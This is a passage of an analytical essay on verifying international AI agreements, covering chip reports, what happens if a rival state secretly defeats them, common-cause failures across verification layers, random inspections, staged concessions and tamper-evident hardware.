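Nuclear inspectors had more reliable evidence. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used radiation detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use this example to argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check independently, while AI has nothing comparable. Counting chips is also a physical measurement,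 but it doesn't show what the chips have been computing.

#### After detection

In a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", the political scientist Fred Iklé argued that detection deters a violator only if the violator expects to lose by being caught, which depends on how the injured government responds. That government may hesitate because the evidence is ambiguous, its voters don't want another arms race, or its leaders don't want to admit that their treaty has failed.

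Britain responded weakly to German rearmament. Hitler announced in March 1935 that Germany would ignore the military limits of the Treaty of Versailles. Three months later, Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a much larger fleet than the treaty allowed. The US response to the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak was also weak, since its accusations did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme.

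Clean chip reports would make officials hesitate more, since the reports give them a reason to dismiss what a spy tells them. Even a year of argument would use up a third of the time available.

MIRI's draft treaty provides for sanctions and, if those fail, for states to disrupt the forbidden project by other means. MIRI also argues that a coalition with control of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deal with countries that refused to join. Such enforcement would be much less effective against the United States or China, which would lead the coalition and could block action against themselves.

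#### Whether the honest state could catch up

The honest state can also respond by resuming its own AI development, and how fast it catches up depends heavily on what it gave up. Suppose the rival has finished the last run in the table, worth 3.4 × 10^28 operations, and the honest state has two million H100-class chips, roughly what China had in total at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimates. If the honest state stopped all research, it must make up for three years of better algorithms with more operations, which would take about 16 months even if it could use every chip at once. If it knows the rival's algorithms, it needs only 1.25 × 10^27 operations, which would take about 18 days.

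Neither figure is realistic, since no state could switch all its chips to one project overnight, and the rival would keep going in the meantime. But a limit on training seems much easier to recover from than a ban on research. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for the ban, since without it better algorithms would gradually make the limit on operations useless. However, the ban also means that an honest state would need much longer to catch up with a cheater.

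How soon the honest state can use its chips freely also depends on the kind of agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, it can do so as soon as it decides to leave, but under a ruleset-based one it must first find a way to unlock them, which could take a long time if the rival refuses to sign the necessary update. A quick exit is dangerous too, because both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips and a strong reason to hurry.

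### Four ways a pause could turn out

Whether a secretly violated pause is worse than an open race depends on what one fears. The table uses invented figures to compare four outcomes for a state that starts roughly level with its rival. In the third row, the state is honest and its rival cheats.

| Outcome | Chance of a decisive lead for the rival | Chance of losing control of AI | Rank if one fears only the rival's lead | Rank if one fears only loss of control |
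|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 35% | 20% | 3 | 4 |
| Kept pause | 5% | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Pause secretly violated by one side | 60% | 8% | 4 | 2 |
| Pause secretly violated by both | 30% | 12% | 2 | 3 |

A pause that only the rival violates is the worst outcome for someone who fears the rival's lead and the second best for someone who fears loss of control. For both, the best outcome is a pause that both sides keep. A violation by the rival alone is better than an open race if losing control is more than about 2.1 times as bad as the rival gaining a decisive lead. Above 7.5 times, it is also better than a pause that both sides violate.

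Most governments would presumably rather be conquered by humans than lose control of AI and be destroyed by it. For this reason, *International Security Applications* says its model is unrealistic in treating the two outcomes as equally bad. Scher and colleagues at MIRI give far more weight to loss of control. They regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, so they would accept a considerable risk of cheating to avoid a race. But they acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a covert project and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superhuman AI themselves.

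The low figure for loss of control under a one-sided violation is open to dispute. It is low because a single project with limited chips progresses more slowly than an open race. But a secret project can't consult outside safety researchers, and anyone who warns about it publicly exposes it. If this made the rival careless enough to raise the chance of losing control from 8% to 20%, the one-sided violation would no longer be safer than an open race in any respect.

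The figures also depend on the state's starting position. By the break-even formula, someone who fears only the rival's lead should prefer no mechanism if the chance of a secret break is above 55%. If the state is well ahead, so that the rival's chance of a decisive lead in an open race is 15% instead of 35%, the threshold falls to 18%. A leading state gains less from a pause and loses more if the rival cheats during it, which may help explain why Amodei, who runs a leading American company, insists on verification.

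### How much harm it does

If an agreement relies mainly on chip reports, the attributable share *a* is probably between 0.5 and 0.9, because the state would not have signed without them. In the early years of a treaty like MIRI's, 0.1 to 0.3 seems more likely, since physical inspections would provide most of the verification. These figures would be lower for a government that fears loss of control enough to pause anyway.

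The yearly harm *h* comes from the honest state standing still while the rival advances. The rival's chips alone don't cause it, because in an open race the rival would use the same chips and many others. In the hidden-cluster table, the rival gains 14 months of lead in four years, an average of about 3.5 months per year of exposure, with no gain in the first year and the largest gains later.

The exposure time *t* is probably between two and six years. This range is the earlier estimates for discovery plus up to a year for the government to accept the evidence and act. The Soviet case shows it could be much longer, though the Soviet Union's rivals had no right to inspect anything. If *a* is 0.7, the reliance loss is about ten months of lead when *t* is four years and about two months when *t* is two years.

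Multiplying these figures is misleading if a certain lead would settle the contest for good. It is then better to estimate how likely the cheating is to stay secret until the rival has that lead. Suppose the rival needs an eight-month lead, which takes it three years to build, and its project is as hard to find as the rival's ten sites in the earlier example. The last column multiplies the chance that the project stays secret for three years by an *a* of 0.7, which gives the share of a decisive defeat attributable to the broken mechanism.

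| Other checks still in place | Chance of three years' secrecy | Attributable share of a decisive defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspections and full intelligence collection | 5% | 3% |
| Full intelligence collection, but no visits to sites with clean reports | 19% | 13% |
| Neither | 55% | 38% |

The loss in the last row is more than ten times the loss in the first, although the treaty, the break and the hidden chips are the same. A pause is most dangerous if the government also cuts its inspections and intelligence because it trusts the same reports.

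## How independent checks and reversible concessions limit the harm

A government can rely on chip reports and still limit what it loses if they are false. Different precautions lower each factor of the reliance loss. The attributable share *a* falls if other evidence would have justified most of the relaxation anyway, as when a treaty rests mainly on inspections. The yearly harm *h* falls if concessions are small or easy to undo. The exposure time *t* falls if someone runs checks that the broken chips can't influence.

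### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole AI agreement alone. In the table, the host is the state whose data centres are being inspected, and the verifier is whoever inspects them.

| Layer | How it could expose forbidden training | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps signed records of the code and data it ran | The chip maker designs them and usually approves the firmware; the host has the chips |
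| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips, for comparison with the work the host declared | Both sides vet the devices, which sit in the host's data centres |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Both sides vet the sensors; the verifier supplies and runs the trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff meet the verifier regularly and can report violations in confidence | The host has power over the staff |
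| Interviews | False stories turn out to be inconsistent | The host has power over the staff |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal hidden work | The verifier alone |

When a rival has secretly broken the chips, the most useful layers are those that neither the rival nor the chip maker controls. Only intelligence fully meets that description. Taps and sensors come closest among the technical layers, because the verifier can buy them from suppliers it trusts and attach them to existing chips. But precise checks might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip. The best taps would also require redesigning the hardware next to the chip, and sensors could miss a small violation that falls within their margin of error.

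The layers that depend on the host's staff are cheap and could start soon, but a determined state can undermine them. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such a state can hide the violation from anyone who might talk, choose loyal people and threaten their families. They assume that whistleblower programmes can work for academic research in open societies, but not for militaries or secret government projects.

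Counting layers can also overstate the protection. Baker and colleagues list four things a verifier must establish: that the host really did the work it declared, that this work follows the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. A cheater will exploit whichever of these is checked least well. Taps and sensors can't monitor a data centre where nobody has installed them. If six checks cover the declared chips and only two cover hidden ones, a state that can hide its chips has to beat only those two.

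### The arithmetic of independence

Two checks are independent if a violation that escapes one is no more likely than any other to escape the second. The chance of escaping both is then the product of the two miss rates. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheater beats one check 20% of the time and another 5% of the time, and so beats both 1% of the time. Two independent checks that each miss 20% of violations let through 4%, and six let through about 0.006%.

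A common-cause failure is one event that defeats several checks at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a failure has defeated both checks, and that each misses 20% of violations otherwise. The combined miss rate is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 13.6%.

The next table extends the calculation to more checks.

| Number of checks | Missed if independent | Missed with a 10% chance of a common-cause failure |
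|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 10.0% |

Adding checks beyond the third barely lowers the miss rate. Going from three to six lowers it by 0.7 percentage points, while halving the chance of a common-cause failure lowers it by about five. Reliability engineers call the share of a component's failures that have a common cause the beta factor. Each check fails 28% of the time, and 10 of those 28 points come from the common cause, so the beta factor is about 36%.

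Extra layers can make misplaced trust worse. Suppose an official starts with a 20% estimate that a rival is cheating, and all six checks then come back clean. If she believes the checks are independent, and none of them gives false alarms, her estimate falls to about 1 in 60,000. The correct figure, allowing for the common cause, is about 1 in 41. With an estimate as low as 1 in 60,000, she may make concessions that she would not have made based on chip reports alone.

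Engineers have learned not to assume that failures are independent. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells reactor operators that common-cause failures can be a major reason why highly redundant systems fail. Knight and Leveson's classic software experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately also fail separately. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a program to the same requirements, and each program went through a million tests. Many failed in the same way on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson concluded that for this problem the assumption of independent errors "does not hold" (quoted in Ganssle). *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) adds that the programs were individually extremely reliable. A good record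 for each check is therefore no evidence that the checks will fail at different times.

The programmers had not copied from each other or shared a supplier. The most likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and some parts of catching a cheating state could be too.

### What could defeat several checks at once

For AI chips, the most obvious common cause of failure is a shared signing key. If someone who extracts a single key from the chip can forge attestation, location pings and renewable operating licences, those three mechanisms should count as one check.

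Firmware poses a similar problem. A chip's records of its own work are trustworthy only if its firmware is, and malicious firmware can falsely report that it is genuine. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to open some chips and read the memory that stores the firmware.

Layers that seem unrelated could fail together if they share a chip supplier. The analog-sensor layer relies partly on re-running samples of the host's work, and the easiest way to do that is on the same kind of chip. A flaw planted in that product line could corrupt both the original records and the computers that check them. Baker and colleagues propose that the host convert its code to run on the verifier's own hardware as well. The verifier could also run the same test on chips from different suppliers, because two separate saboteurs are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer.

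The three layers that rely on human sources could also all fail for the same reason. If only a few carefully chosen people know about the violation, there may be no whistleblower, no one who gives a strange answer in an interview, and no one for a spy to recruit. But breaking the chips takes people too, so these layers could reveal that someone had sabotaged the technical ones.

AI auditors might create a new common cause of failure. Baker and colleagues expect that AI agents may eventually analyse the data from chips, taps and sensors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. If similar models analysed the taps and the sensors, a trick that fooled one model would probably fool the other.

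Nobody knows how likely any of these failures is, and the 10% in the table is only an illustration. But a government can ask whether any two checks share a key, a supplier, software or a small group of people. A chip report shares very little with a surprise visit by an inspector who brings her own equipment, but the report and a video tour on the owner's camera both depend on the owner.

### Keeping inspections that find nothing

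Independent checks stay useful only if officials don't cut one because another gave a clean result. As with intelligence gathering, the second check matters most when the first is secretly broken.

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that adding guards to nuclear sites can make them less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three reasons: one failure can defeat several guards, each guard may leave the work to the others, and an organisation that feels protected may take more risks. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simplified security system, two of the three held up, including the one about shared failures. A simulation is weak evidence about real organisations, but the second and third reasons closely resemble the complacency and risk compensation that experiments have found in individuals.

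One remedy is a rule that clean reports can be used to decide where to send extra inspectors, but never to reduce the number of random visits below a fixed minimum. That minimum can be quite low. In the example of 1,000 data centres, of which a rival secretly controls ten, discovering the break takes 5.5 years on average if inspectors visit only sites with bad reports, and 2.1 years if they also make 43 random visits a year to sites with clean reports. With 20 random visits a year it takes 2.9 years, so fewer than half the random visits achieve about three quarters of the improvement.

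Twenty visits are less than a sixth of what one American export control officer now makes in a year, although a large data centre takes longer to check than most buyers' premises. A budget could easily cover them. The greater danger is that they would look pointless, because in most years they would find nothing. A manager under pressure to show results would rather send the inspector to a site with a bad report.

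A minimum set by law might resist that pressure if the visits had their own funding, perhaps from a fee on chip exports, and if someone outside the agency chose the sites at random. Otherwise the agency could meet its quota with easy visits to friendly companies. Congress could also make the looser export limits lapse in any year when the agency misses the minimum, which would give chip companies a reason to lobby for inspectors. But a government that badly wants the exports can waive or repeal the rule. A minimum of several hundred visits probably wouldn't last, though one of 20 might well.

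Treaties tend to set a maximum number of inspections rather than a minimum, because the inspected state wants to limit the intrusion. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. A government that wanted a minimum would therefore have to commit itself to using the visits the treaty allowed.

### Which concessions a government can undo

How much a discovery helps depends on what the government has already given away.

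| Concession | What the government can do after discovering a break | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Withdraw it and stop further shipments | Chips already shipped |
| Rented computing | Cut off access the same day | Models already trained |
| Fewer inspections | Resume them once it has staff | Cheating that inspectors missed |
| Less intelligence collection | Point satellites at the rival again | The years it takes to recruit new sources |
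| Paused AI project | Restart it | The rival's head start |
| Shared AI research | Share no more | What the rival has learned |

Renting chips to a rival is usually safer than selling them. Suppose a rival can misuse 10,000 chips, each useful for five years, and someone discovers this after two years. If the rival bought the chips, it gets 50,000 chip-years. If it rented them from a data centre that its own government doesn't control, it gets 20,000. The rival can still keep any model it trained in those two years, so renting's advantage is smaller for someone who worries mainly about a single large training run.

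#### Making concessions in stages

A government can also limit the harm by conceding a little at a time. In the earlier illustration, the United States sells a rival a million chips with a built-in limit that the rival can secretly remove. Suppose the sale is split into four yearly batches of 250,000 and stops if anyone discovers the break. If the chance of discovery is 49% a year, as in the data-centre example with random inspections, the rival gets about 480,000 chips on average. If it is 18%, as in that example without random inspections, the rival gets about 760,000. Staging the sale therefore helps much more if someone is also looking for the break.

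A rival could defeat this plan by obeying the rules until the last batch arrives. Three years of clean reports would then be evidence only that it was willing to wait. Waiting would still reduce what it gains, because the early chips age. If each chip is useful for five years, the rival gets 3.5 million chip-years after waiting, compared with 5 million if it had received all the chips at once and cheated immediately.

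The decision to release the next batch should therefore depend on new evidence about the mechanism, for example from a fresh attempt by skilled outsiders to break it or a close examination of chips already delivered. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend that the technology itself go through pilot programmes, then attacks by world-class testers, and only then mass production.

Harack and colleagues discuss staging for a different reason. States negotiating an agreement fear a sudden shift in power, so a gradual start can make a deal possible. One of their tools is cryptographic escrow, in which a state commits to information, such as a list of its sensitive sites, without revealing it yet, and can't change it later without being caught. The delay before it reveals the list could start long and shorten as trust grows. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the original list might be a lie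 that nobody detects until much later. Escrow could therefore lengthen *t*, unless the verifier can demand to see randomly chosen parts of the list early.

A pause in AI development can also proceed in stages. In the earlier estimate, a rival with 100,000 hidden chips had no lead after one year of cheating and a lead of about three months after two years. A first pause of one year, which ends unless both sides renew it, would therefore carry little risk. But the honest state would learn little from it, since a rival that had broken the mechanism would send clean reports throughout.

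### Evidence of tampering

Ansari would accept hardware that is tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves traces, even if it isn't tamper-proof. His standard depends on the attacker. Companies that want to avoid a rule would mostly attack the software, and existing kinds of protection can in principle stop them. Well-funded criminals can buy equipment that extracts secrets by measuring a chip's power use. A state can take a chip apart in a laboratory and edit its circuits with an ion beam. For companies and criminals, it's enough to make cheating cost more than obeying the rules. Against a state, an inspector should be able to find signs of an attack later.

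Harack and colleagues are blunter about states: "unrestricted physical access to hardware undermines all potential hardware governance". If they are right, anyone waiting for a tamper-proof chip will do so indefinitely.

Tamper evidence works well with random sampling. If a state has altered 1% of its chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, as long as they recognise the signs. Even if the examination destroyed all 300 chips, at about $25,000 each, it would cost $7.5 million, or 0.03% of a $25 billion sale. If the state has altered only 0.1%, the inspectors need to examine about 3,000 chips for the same chance.

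None of this works unless inspectors examine the chips, because a broken seal that nobody sees has no effect on the exposure time. The sample they examine must come from all the chips, and the host must not choose it. A state could throw away the chips it had opened, so inspectors would also need a registry that showed which chips were missing.

Ansari's argument also has a gap. The attack he fears most from states is a backdoor planted at the factory, which leaves no signs of tampering on the finished chip. To find it, inspectors would have to strip the chip layer by layer, scan it and compare the result with an approved design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. Exploiting a firmware flaw over a network may also leave no physical trace. Tamper-evident design is therefore much more useful against attacks that a state has to repeat chip by chip than against those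 that could defeat a whole product line at once.

### Whether caution costs too much

All these precautions reduce G, the gain that justified the mechanism. If a government keeps every inspector and delays every sale, it may get little benefit from chip reports.

The break-even formula can show how much caution is worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a working mechanism is worth 10 to a government that relies on it fully, with 4 coming from the cheating it stops and 6 from savings and concessions. With minimum inspections and staged concessions, the government gives up 2 of those 6 but cuts its reliance loss R from 50 to 20. If it relaxes nothing, it keeps only the 4 and has no reliance loss. The residual benefit D also shrinks as the government relies less on the reports, because the government saves less.

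| Reliance on the reports | G | R | D | Break-even probability | Net value if the chance of a break is 2% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 50 | 5 | 18% | 8.9 | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| Partial | 8 | 20 | 4 | 33% | 7.5 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| None | 4 | 0 | 2 | never worse than no mechanism | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Full reliance is best if the chance of a secret break is below about 6%, the partly cautious policy is best between about 6% and 18%, and no reliance is best above that. The objection is right about a mechanism that almost certainly works, since a government that insisted on every precaution in that case would lose more than half of the gain. But AI chips get so little outside testing that few governments could honestly put the chance of a break by a rival state below 6%, though they might for ordinary smugglers.

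The bottom row also holds only if the mechanism would exist without concessions. Chip companies may accept location checks only because the checks let them sell more, and a rival may accept taps in its data centres only in return for chips or a treaty. If so, a government that relaxes nothing gets no reports, and its gain is zero. A state that joins a pause has even less room for caution, because stopping its own project is the concession. It can still insist on a short first term and keep its researchers and chips ready to restart within weeks.
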